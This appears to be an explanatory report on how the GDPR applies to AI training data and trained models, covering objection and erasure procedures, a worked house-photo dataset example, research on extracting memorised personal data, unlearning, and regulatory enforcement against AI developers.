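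A developer may ask a person making a request for a link, a username or an approximate date. If it has reasonable doubts about the person's identity, it can request proof, but the proof should suit the request. Someone who wants to delete a forum account's posts can show control of the account by logging in or posting a code there. A passport scan would prove little, since the forum never had their legal name, and it would give the developer more sensitive data than the posts did.

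Correction works differently in a training set. A developer can fix the label if a labeller has recorded a tidy kitchen as derelict, but if a scraped article wrongly names a man as a burglar, the error is in the original page and the developer has copied it faithfully. The CJEU held in *Nowak* that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so an exam candidate could not use the right to rectification to change his wrong answers. A developer could similarly argue that the article is accurate for its purpose because it only needs examples of newspaper prose. That argument is weak if the model may repeat the accusation, and deleting the article is simpler than justifying keeping it.

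A person can demand erasure under Article 17 if, for example, the developer no longer needs the data, processed them unlawfully, or has no overriding grounds to keep processing them after the person objects. People whose data a developer has scraped will mostly rely on the last two. The developer has to look for duplicates and backup copies, or the deleted item may return when someone restores an old version.

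### Copies that others hold

Under Article 19, the developer must tell recipients about corrections and restrictions as well as erasures, and must name the recipients if the person asks. The developer therefore needs to record who received which version of the dataset, starting before the first request arrives.

Telling a recipient about an erasure request does not guarantee that it will delete the data. A labelling contractor has to follow the developer's instructions, but another company that uses the dataset for its own purposes decides for itself whether the GDPR requires it to delete its copy. If it refuses, the person has to pursue the request with that company, so the right to learn the recipients' names is useful.

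Erasure also leaves the original web page online, where other developers can scrape it. Someone who wants a photograph to disappear should first ask the website to remove it.

### What house blurring shows about objections

Google has tested an objection procedure on millions of households by letting residents have their homes blurred in Street View. According to the CNPD's instructions, a resident opens the image, clicks "Report a problem" and submits a form. German residents do not have to give a reason, which goes beyond what the text of Article 21 requires of Google. They could also object before the images were published.

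In 2010, before Street View launched in twenty German cities, Google reported that 244,237 of about 8.5 million households, or 2.9%, had asked it to blur their homes. These requests followed months of press coverage, which a scraper's opt-out form is unlikely to receive. The figure does not show how many of the other 97% were content, had never heard of the procedure, or meant to use it but never did.

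The procedure has several weaknesses:

- The resident has to find the images and check again when Google publishes new ones.
- A request to Google has no effect on other map services.
- Blurring does not reach copies that someone has already downloaded. If a developer scraped the street in March and Google blurs the house in April, the developer still has the clear picture.
- The proof of address that Google now requires in Germany gives it a document it did not have before.
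- One tenant can have the front of a whole block blurred, even if the other residents want it visible.

Google blurs faces and number plates automatically, so people need to act only when the software misses something. Dataset builders can do the same, and should use an objection procedure to catch what their filters miss rather than as a substitute for filtering.

### Who carries the burden

Campaigners argue that opt-outs put the work on the wrong people. To use one, someone has to know that a developer exists, that it scraped a certain website, and that the site mentions them. They then have to find the form and repeat the process for every other developer. In an October summary of its draft, the EDPB describes scraping as typically operating "invisibly" (reported in Rijo, 2026, *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*).

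EPIC, an American privacy organisation, argued in comments to the EDPB in October 2026 that scraping for AI training is nearly always unlawful. It also criticised the draft for omitting data brokers, who may build huge datasets without taking the recommended precautions. If a broker tells nobody what it has collected, people cannot object before a developer buys the data. Max Schrems warns in The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data 'land grab' looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026) that, under the proposed changes to EU law, everything people have ever entered into digital systems "becomes fair game for AI corporations to use".

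Developers reply that the opt-out is one of several protections. EAIF (2026), an industry group, stresses that the proposed rule on legitimate interest for AI would keep both the right to object and the mandatory balancing test. It says that legal uncertainty has already led European companies to train models outside the EU, which does not help the people in the data. Developers can also point out that a scraper would have to identify everyone to contact them, and so would collect more personal data than it needs for training.

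There is a good case for the exemption from individual notice, but opt-outs work tolerably well only where the developer can message everyone whose data it uses, as a social network can with its users. A developer that scrapes the web should therefore not treat a small number of objections as evidence that people approve.

### A notice and procedure for the house-photo dataset

The company behind the house-photo dataset holds 200,000 European photographs and has not informed anyone. If the GDPR applies to the company, it is already late in doing so, and the one-month limit has probably passed for most of the photographs.

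The company knows where the homes are, so it can't simply claim that contacting people would take disproportionate effort. At about €1 for printing and postage, a letter for every European photograph would cost at most €200,000, and less if several photographs show the same home. A regulator could well expect such letters for recent street-level pictures. Letters work less well for listings, because the seller has often moved out and the letter would reach the buyer instead. The company could ask the listing sites to forward a message to sellers, and publish a notice for everyone else. If it took the street pictures with its own cameras, it should also have informed passers-by at the time.

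The public notice could read:

> We are [company, address]. Our EU representative is [name, address]. We hold about 200,000 photographs of house fronts and rooms in EU countries, with their dates, locations and our grades of each home's condition. Some show people or belongings. We obtained them between [dates] from the websites and street-level cameras listed at [link].
>
> We want to use the photographs to train a model that estimates the value and condition of homes. We will sell the model to lenders. Our legal basis is our legitimate interest in developing this product. We do not use these photographs to make decisions about you. Our labelling contractor sees them, but lenders do not. We store them in the United States under [safeguard, with a link to a copy] and will delete them on [date].
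>
> **You can object, and you do not have to give a reason.** If you object by [date, at least eight weeks from now], we will leave your home out of the model. If you object later, we will leave it out of future models.
>
> You can also ask us to send you a copy of your data, correct it, delete it or restrict how we use it. To object or make a request, you can use [form], email [email] or write to either address above. You can also complain to your data protection authority.

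Article 21 requires the company to present the right to object separately from other information, so it has its own paragraph. The notice should appear in the language of each country where the company collected photographs. The company would then handle requests as follows:

1. **Receive.** Ask for the address or the listing's link, and roughly when the person lived there. Do not require an account.
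2. **Set aside.** Keep all matching photographs out of training from the same day.
3. **Check.** Accept objections without proof, because wrongly deleting a training picture does little harm. Before sending anyone copies of bedroom photographs, ask for evidence that they lived there at the time, such as an old bill with the irrelevant details blacked out.
4. **Search.** Look for the location and the link, then for duplicates of the pictures found. Have an employee check the results, since coordinates may point to the house next door.
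5. **Delete.** Remove the photographs from the dataset, the backups and the contractor's copy, and tell any other recipient. Keep a coded version of the address so that the next collection skips the home.
6. **Reply.** Within a month, tell the person what the company deleted, whether it had already used the pictures to train a model, and how to complain. Give reasons for any refusal.

The company needs exact locations to follow this procedure, but it should delete them to protect residents. It can keep them until the eight weeks have passed and it has dealt with the requests, then delete them before training starts. Under Recital 64, a company should not keep personal data only to be able to answer possible future requests. Someone who writes a year later can still send the listing photographs, and the company can search for matches.

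## What the law requires of a model trained on personal data

A developer that deletes its training data may still hold personal data in the trained model. If the model contains personal data, storing, selling or running it is processing and needs a lawful basis. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR applies to its training but not to the model itself.

### Whether a model contains personal data

A trained model consists mainly of numbers, called parameters, which the training software adjusts until the outputs fit the examples. Nobody can open the file and read a sentence or see a photograph in it. *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, a July 2024 discussion paper from Hamburg's data protection regulator (HmbBfDI), argues more broadly that a large language model stores no personal data.

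Before a language model is trained, software cuts the text into tokens, which are usually shorter than a word, and gives each one a number. In the paper's example, the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then captures how likely one token is to follow another in a given context. In the HmbBfDI's view, "ller" often follows "Mü" because of a pattern in the German language, and that pattern does not relate to any Mia Müller. The IP addresses and vehicle numbers in the CJEU's cases were different because their function was to point to a particular device or vehicle.

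This view has three consequences. Storing a language model is not processing personal data. People can demand access, correction or erasure for a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not for the model itself. And if the developer trained the model unlawfully, a company that later uses it does not violate the GDPR by using it.

The argument about fragments would also apply to a text file, which stores letters as numbers. No single letter relates to anyone, yet a file containing Mia Müller's medical history is personal data. It makes more sense to ask whether someone can extract the information, as the EDPB did in Opinion 28/2024, five months after the Hamburg paper.

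The EDPB considers that information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the link, and that a model's parameters may have "absorbed" personal data. It treats a model as anonymous only if two things are insignificant, taking into account all the means someone is reasonably likely to use:

- the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model
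- the likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

Both conditions must hold for every person in the training data. A model whose purpose is to provide personal data, such as a voice generator tuned on one person's recordings to imitate that person, can never meet them. The authorities assess all other models case by case, and they may expect less testing of a model that only a few employees can access than of one that anybody can download.

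The HmbBfDI knew that attackers had extracted training data from language models, but it argued that a model may produce a matching text by coincidence. It also argued that an attack takes expertise and money, that the attacker needs the original training data to check the results, and that the attack may be a crime in Germany. If these arguments are right, extraction is not a means that anyone is reasonably likely to use, and a model could pass even the EDPB's test.

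Other regulators are less confident than Hamburg's. Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), states that models can reproduce personal information from their training data word for word. France's regulator, the CNIL, considers in *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects' rights* (2026) that large language models trained on public sources generally contain personal data. Hamburg could cite Denmark's authority in support, and the CJEU has not yet ruled on the question, but a developer that relied on Hamburg's paper today would be going against an opinion addressed to every authority in the EU.

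### How much training data researchers have recovered

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a stranger's phone number on one attempt and not on the next. If a model produces a certain text with probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. If p is 2%, that chance is 48% after 32 attempts and 87% after 100. Anyone who tests a model with only one attempt per prompt will therefore miss much of what it can reveal.

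*Leak It* (Maricato, 2026) tested whether Pythia, a family of open language models whose training text is public, would reproduce personal data from that text. Maricato picked 500 documents from it, 300 with a real email address and 200 with a real phone number. The model received the words just before the address or number and had to continue the text. The experiment used 32 attempts. A document counted as leaked only if the model produced the exact address or number and did not also produce it after unrelated text, as it might with a well-known helpline.

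The largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, leaked 83 of the 500, or 16.6%, while the smallest, with 410 million, leaked 5.6%. The largest model's rate was 35.8% when the preceding text was computer code or similar material and 12.1% when it was ordinary prose. Removing duplicate documents before training made no measurable difference.

This undermines Hamburg's argument about effort. The main experiments needed less than 50 hours on single, widely available graphics processors, and Maricato has published the tool. But the attacker must already have the text that precedes the address. The control also does not rule out a good guess, since a model given "Jane Smith of Acme" can produce a likely email address even if that address was not in its training data.

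An attacker can sometimes extract personal data from a model without already having a passage from its training data. In *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026), researchers gave the open model GPT-J-6B an email header with the sender, recipient and subject left blank, 5,000 times. On average over three runs, the replies contained 374 different email addresses from the model's training data, which included the emails of Enron, a bankrupt American energy company. The researchers checked each address against those emails because a model asked for an address nearly always makes up a plausible one.

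#### Telling memory from guesswork

Hamburg was right that a match alone proves little. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, propose comparing how a model completes texts it was trained on with how it completes similar texts it was not trained on. They gave the open model OLMo 2 32B the beginnings of Wikipedia passages and checked whether it reproduced the next ten tokens exactly. It did so for 7.54% of the passages in its training data and 1.84% of newer passages outside it. On these figures, about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was ordinary predictability, and coincidence does not explain the rest.

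Outsiders usually cannot make this comparison for commercial models because they do not know the training data. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) relies on length instead. If a model reproduces a long and distinctive passage almost word for word, chance is not a credible explanation. This method works well for novels but badly for personal data, which are often as short as a phone number.

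A model can also memorise text that nobody will ever extract. Cooper and colleagues found that a probability as low as 10⁻²⁷ of generating a book passage could be evidence that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised it, because the model gave comparable unseen text even lower probabilities. A billion attempts would have only about a one in 10¹⁸ chance of producing such a passage. Under the EDPB's test, that passage alone would hardly stop a model from being anonymous, because the likelihood of obtaining it is insignificant. The developer would still have to consider attacks on the parameters themselves.

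Memorisation rates vary a great deal between models and methods. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) cites earlier estimates that language models memorise between 0.1% and 10% of their training sequences. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) reports a low rate for a newer type of model, which fills in gaps anywhere in a text. The researchers recovered at most 0.41% of snippets word for word from a model with 8 billion parameters when they revealed both ends of each snippet, and 0.18% when they revealed only the beginning. A developer that tries only one kind of attack may therefore find less than half of what another kind would.

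A test result can also go out of date. *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data* (2026) reports that Enron email addresses that three models had memorised became easier to extract after further training on harmless facts that contained no personal data. The models had 8 to 671 billion parameters. Their reasoning and refusal behaviour changed little, so the usual checks before a release would not have revealed the problem. The experiment covered only one collection of American emails, but it gives anyone who retrains a bought model a reason to test it again.

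#### Images and models that only classify

*Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that an earlier attack on image generators recovered 1,280 training images from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of tiny photographs. The attackers had a searchable copy of the training set and several models to compare, which an outsider would rarely have.

The size of the training set affects how readily an image model reproduces its training pictures. *A Minimal Masked Diffusion Language Model as an Associative Memory* (2026) hid 95% of a training picture and had models fill in the rest. Models trained on small datasets restored the original closely. When the models generated pictures from scratch, the share that copied a training picture rose as the training set shrank. These results come from small research models, but they suggest that a firm adapting an image model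 to a few hundred of its own photographs has more reason to worry about copying than one training on millions.

A model that only returns a score or a category cannot output an email address, but it may still reveal whether someone's record was in the training set. Working this out from the model's outputs is called membership inference, and it is often possible because the model is more confident about records it has already seen. If a model was trained only on patients with one disease, knowing that someone's record was used reveals their diagnosis. Maricato reports that Knolle and colleagues studied medical classifiers in 2026 and found that an attack could look almost useless on average while some patients remained highly exposed. A low average success rate therefore does not show that a model passes the EDPB's test, which has to hold for every person.

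### Showing that a model is anonymous

The developer has to prove that its model is anonymous. The EDPB considers that the authority may find a breach of the accountability principle if it cannot confirm from the developer's documents that the anonymisation measures worked. Ideally, the documents describe the data sources, what the developer removed, the training method, and the attacks used to test the model, including who carried them out, how, and with what result. Passing a test is evidence only that the model resists that attack.

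CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026) gives developers a procedure. They first look for signs that the model may have memorised people's data:

- names, faces, addresses or other precise details in the training set
- rare or duplicate records
- many parameters compared with the amount of data
- overfitting, which means that the model fits its training examples too closely
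- no formal protection such as differential privacy
- later training on personal data
- a function that generates text, images or sound like those in the training set
- successful attacks on similar models.

A single sign that a model may reveal personal data from its training set is sometimes enough to require attack tests, and the absence of any such sign does not prove that the data is safe. In one CNIL example, a model recognises household appliances from electricity use. If only a few homes in the training set had a certain appliance, the model may be noticeably more confident about those homes, which reveals that their data was used in training.

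The CNIL recommends testing a model with easy attacks first. Suppose a hospital trains a language model on public text and then on coded medical reports, and simple questions extract personal data that was in the public text. The hospital can stop testing and treat the medical reports as equally exposed, or try harder attacks to find out whether they are.

Using a system built on a model that is not anonymous can still fall outside the GDPR if users cannot access the model directly, and if access limits and output filters make extracting personal data unlikely enough. To show this, the provider must test attacks on the whole system. The CNIL recommends giving users enough of the documentation to check the claim. The model remains personal data for the provider, which still holds it.

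If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider may have suffered a data breach. It would then have to notify the regulator within 72 hours if people are at risk. The CNIL would not necessarily blame a provider that had tested properly and could not have foreseen the new extraction technique, but in serious cases it may require the provider to retrain or withdraw the model.

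### Erasing a person from a model

When a model contains personal data, people's rights over their data extend to the model. To erase someone's data, a developer first has to find it, which is harder in a model than in a dataset because training spreads the influence of each example over many parameters. The CNIL accepts that developers generally cannot locate everything a model has memorised about someone. A developer may ask the person for the prompts that produced the data, or search the training set for the person and then test whether the model reproduces the data found there. The developer also has to check where an answer came from, because many chatbots search the web or a database before they reply, and changing the model would not remove data from those sources.

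There are three ways to respond.

| Method | What happens | Cost | How well it works | Position of the regulators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The developer trains again without the person's data | Highest, and sometimes prohibitive for large models | Removes the data from the model if no copy remains in the training set | The CNIL considers it the most effective method |
| Unlearning | The developer alters the existing parameters to remove the data's influence | Aims to avoid the cost of full retraining | Still a subject of research, with no general way to trace one person's data | The CNIL encourages the research, and the EDPB lists unlearning among possible extra safeguards |
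| Output filter | Software blocks or changes answers that contain the data | Usually lowest | Leaves the data in the model and fails if users can get round it | The CNIL accepts it if retraining is disproportionate and the filter is effective and robust |

The CNIL ranks these methods but gives no figures, so a developer must measure success on its own model. It could run the same extraction attempts before and after the change, many times and with more than one technique. It should also compare the results with those for people whose data was never in the training set, since a model may output a correct guess even when it no longer stores the fact. The experiment with harmless facts is a reason to repeat the test after any later training, at least for unlearning and filters.

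The CNIL lets developers collect requests and retrain periodically instead of retraining for each one. The GDPR gives them one month to respond, which they can extend by two months for complex requests, and they can use a filter until the next version is ready. They then have to supply the new version to their customers, if necessary under a contract that requires customers to stop using the old one.

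A filter for personal data in general is better than one based on a list of people who have objected. The list is itself sensitive, and a chatbot that stops responding at one particular name reveals that the person with that name objected.

The CNIL also weighs the harm to the person against the cost to the developer. If a public figure asks a developer to remove her official functions from a large language model, the developer may in principle refuse, because retraining is very expensive and the information does little harm. But if an insurer's model reveals how much a named customer received for a claim, the developer must in principle offer a solution. Hamburg reaches a similar result for chatbots by different reasoning. It considers that the model contains nothing to erase, but that the operator must correct or erase personal data in the outputs, and a filter is an obvious way to do so.

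### When the training was unlawful

If a developer had no lawful basis for training a model, the EDPB distinguishes three cases, according to whether the model still contains personal data and who uses the model.

In the first case, **the same controller keeps using a model that contains personal data**. If an authority orders it to delete the data, it cannot keep using them in the model. Without such an order, the effect of the unlawful training on later use depends on the facts, including whether training and use serve separate purposes. A developer that relies on legitimate interest for running the model must treat the unlawful training as a factor against it in the balancing test. People whose data it should not have had are also unlikely to expect it to keep using those data.

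In the second case, **another controller deploys the model**. Each company is responsible for its own processing, so the deployer cannot simply blame the developer. The EDPB expects the deployer to have appropriately assessed whether the developer trained the model unlawfully. The deployer should check where the data came from, including whether they came from a data breach, and whether an authority or court has found an infringement. It cannot justify ignoring a published decision against the developer. How thorough the assessment must be depends on the risks to the people in the training data.

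Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system that processes personal data must declare that the system complies with EU data protection law. The EDPB lets authorities take this declaration into account but does not treat it as conclusive, since the provider wrote it. A buyer that receives the declaration still needs its own lawful basis for processing personal data. Filters that prevent the system from outputting personal data strengthen the buyer's case in the balancing test, and a serious violation by the developer weakens it.

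Under the HmbBfDI's approach, none of this would apply to the buyer, because it attributes violations during training to the developer alone. That attribution is consistent with its view that the model contains no personal data, but anyone who rejects that view has no reason to accept the attribution.

In the third case, **the developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it**. The GDPR then does not apply to running the model, and the unlawful training does not affect its later use. If a bank feeds its customers' data into the model, the GDPR applies to those data, but the unlawful training does not by itself make the bank's processing unlawful.

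This seems to reward a developer that breaks the law and then anonymizes the model, although authorities can still act against the original training. A customer of that developer faces much less legal risk than in the second case, so developers have a strong incentive to claim anonymity. The EDPB warns that merely asserting it is not enough. National law may also be stricter. Italy's data protection code, for example, prohibits the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

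### Powers and penalties

Under Article 58 of the GDPR, an authority can:

- issue a warning or a reprimand
- order a company to comply, for example by informing people or honouring their requests
- restrict or ban the processing, temporarily or permanently
- order the erasure of personal data, even if nobody has asked for it
- suspend transfers to countries outside the EU
- impose a fine, alone or together with other measures.

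According to the EDPB, a data protection authority using its power to order erasure would normally order an AI developer to delete the part of the dataset that it processed unlawfully. If that is impossible, the authority may order the deletion of the whole dataset, the model or both, provided that this is proportionate. It can consider how serious the violation is, how much data is involved, what risks people face, and whether a remedy is technically and financially feasible. A developer that can retrain its model without the unlawful data therefore has a good argument for keeping a new version on the market.

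Article 83 sets two ceilings for fines. Violations of the basic principles, the rules on lawful bases and sensitive data, people's rights or the transfer rules can cost a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For most other duties, such as security and record-keeping, the ceiling is €10 million or 2%. The higher ceiling is €80 million for a company with a turnover of €2 billion and still €20 million for a start-up with a turnover of €5 million, although the fine must be proportionate. People who suffer damage can also sue for compensation under Article 82.

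### The enforcement record

Fines over the training of generative models have been rare, and the Court of Rome annulled the best known, a €15 million fine against OpenAI that Italy's Garante announced in December 2024. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the Garante found that OpenAI had used people's data to train ChatGPT without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also alleged an unreported data breach, an inadequate privacy policy and a lack of age checks. The order also required OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media, according to ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order*.

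The Court of Rome suspended the Garante's decision against OpenAI in March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal, and the court considered only the first. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* explains that the court held that Italy had no right to judge OpenAI, without finding the company innocent. By the time of the Garante's decision, OpenAI had its Irish establishment and so normally answered to the Irish regulator. The court therefore did not rule on whether OpenAI had a lawful basis for training.

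Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) counts one fine, which no longer stands. That count omits the Garante's 2025 fine on Luka, the maker of Replika, but two fines in the first few years of generative AI are still very few.

Ireland's regulator, the DPC, has changed companies' behaviour mostly without fines. After it took X to the High Court in August 2024, the company agreed to suspend its use of Europeans' public posts to train Grok. The agreement covered posts X had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the DPC (2024). X made the commitment permanent the next month and the DPC closed the case, according to The Record's *European data privacy watchdog closes case against X*. A commitment limited to those posts would not by itself stop X from training on later ones.

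The regulator's formal inquiry into the training of Grok covers both lawfulness and transparency, according to the DPC's *Data Protection Commission Announces commencement of inquiry into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2025). It began on 11 April 2025 and, almost 20 months later, does not appear to have led to a decision. The DPC's *Data Protection Commission opens investigation into X (XIUC)* (2026) describes a second inquiry, begun in February 2026, into sexualised images of real people, including children, that users had apparently made with Grok. The second inquiry mainly concerns the model's outputs rather than its training data.

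The regulator has also asked X to stop training models on information that its AI agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about other people. X confirmed in November 2026 that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request*, which relays a POLITICO report.

No regulator ordered a company to delete a model in any of these cases. So far, an interrupted launch has been a greater risk to companies than a fine, and the interruption may affect a customer that has built a service on the model just as much.

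### What a French lender should ask about the house-photo model

The French lender has to comply with the GDPR for its applicants' data either way. It also has to find out whether the model contains personal data about the people in the training photographs. If the model does, the lender falls under the second of the three cases of unlawful training.

The model returns an estimate, so nobody can use it to recreate an image of a stranger's bedroom. But if it accepts an address or a photograph from an old listing, it might return almost exactly the condition grade that the company's contractor gave that home. An employee of the lender could then look up the grade of a neighbour's home. The risk is greatest for unusual homes, such as the only windmill in the dataset, because the model has few similar examples to generalise from.

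Before it signs, the lender should ask:

1. **Where did the photographs come from?** The company should name the websites and cameras, give the dates, and disclose which sites forbade scraping.
2. **What was the lawful basis?** The lender should see the balancing test, the notice to residents and a record of how the company handled objections. If the company believes that the GDPR did not apply to the training, it should explain why in writing.
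3. **Has anyone found a violation?** This covers decisions by regulators and courts, open investigations, and any data that came from a breach.
4. **What did the company remove before training?** Faces, medicines, religious objects and exact locations matter most.
5. **Is the model anonymous, and what tests show it?** The company could compare the model's errors on 1,000 homes from the training set with its errors on 1,000 similar homes that the model has never seen. Much smaller errors on the first group would suggest memorisation. It should report the worst cases and the unusual homes separately, since a good average can hide them.
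6. **Will the lender receive the model or only its estimates?** If the model stays on the company's servers, limits on access and queries can reduce the risk. If the lender gets the file, it has to protect the file against theft, and the tests must include direct attacks on the parameters.
7. **What happens when a resident asks for erasure?** The company should say how often it retrains and how quickly it delivers the new version.
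8. **What happens if a regulator orders the company to delete the model?** The contract should provide for immediate notice, a replacement or refund, and a way for the lender to value homes in the meantime.
9. **May the lender train the model further on its own mortgage files?** If so, it needs a lawful basis for that training and has to repeat the tests afterwards.

Short answers and a sample of the tests might be enough for a model trained only on pictures of house fronts whose locations the company had deleted. But this company also used pictures of bedrooms, some with medicines on the shelf, and had no exception that allowed it to use them. The lender should not buy the model unless the company can show that it deleted those pictures and retrained the model, or that the model is anonymous.
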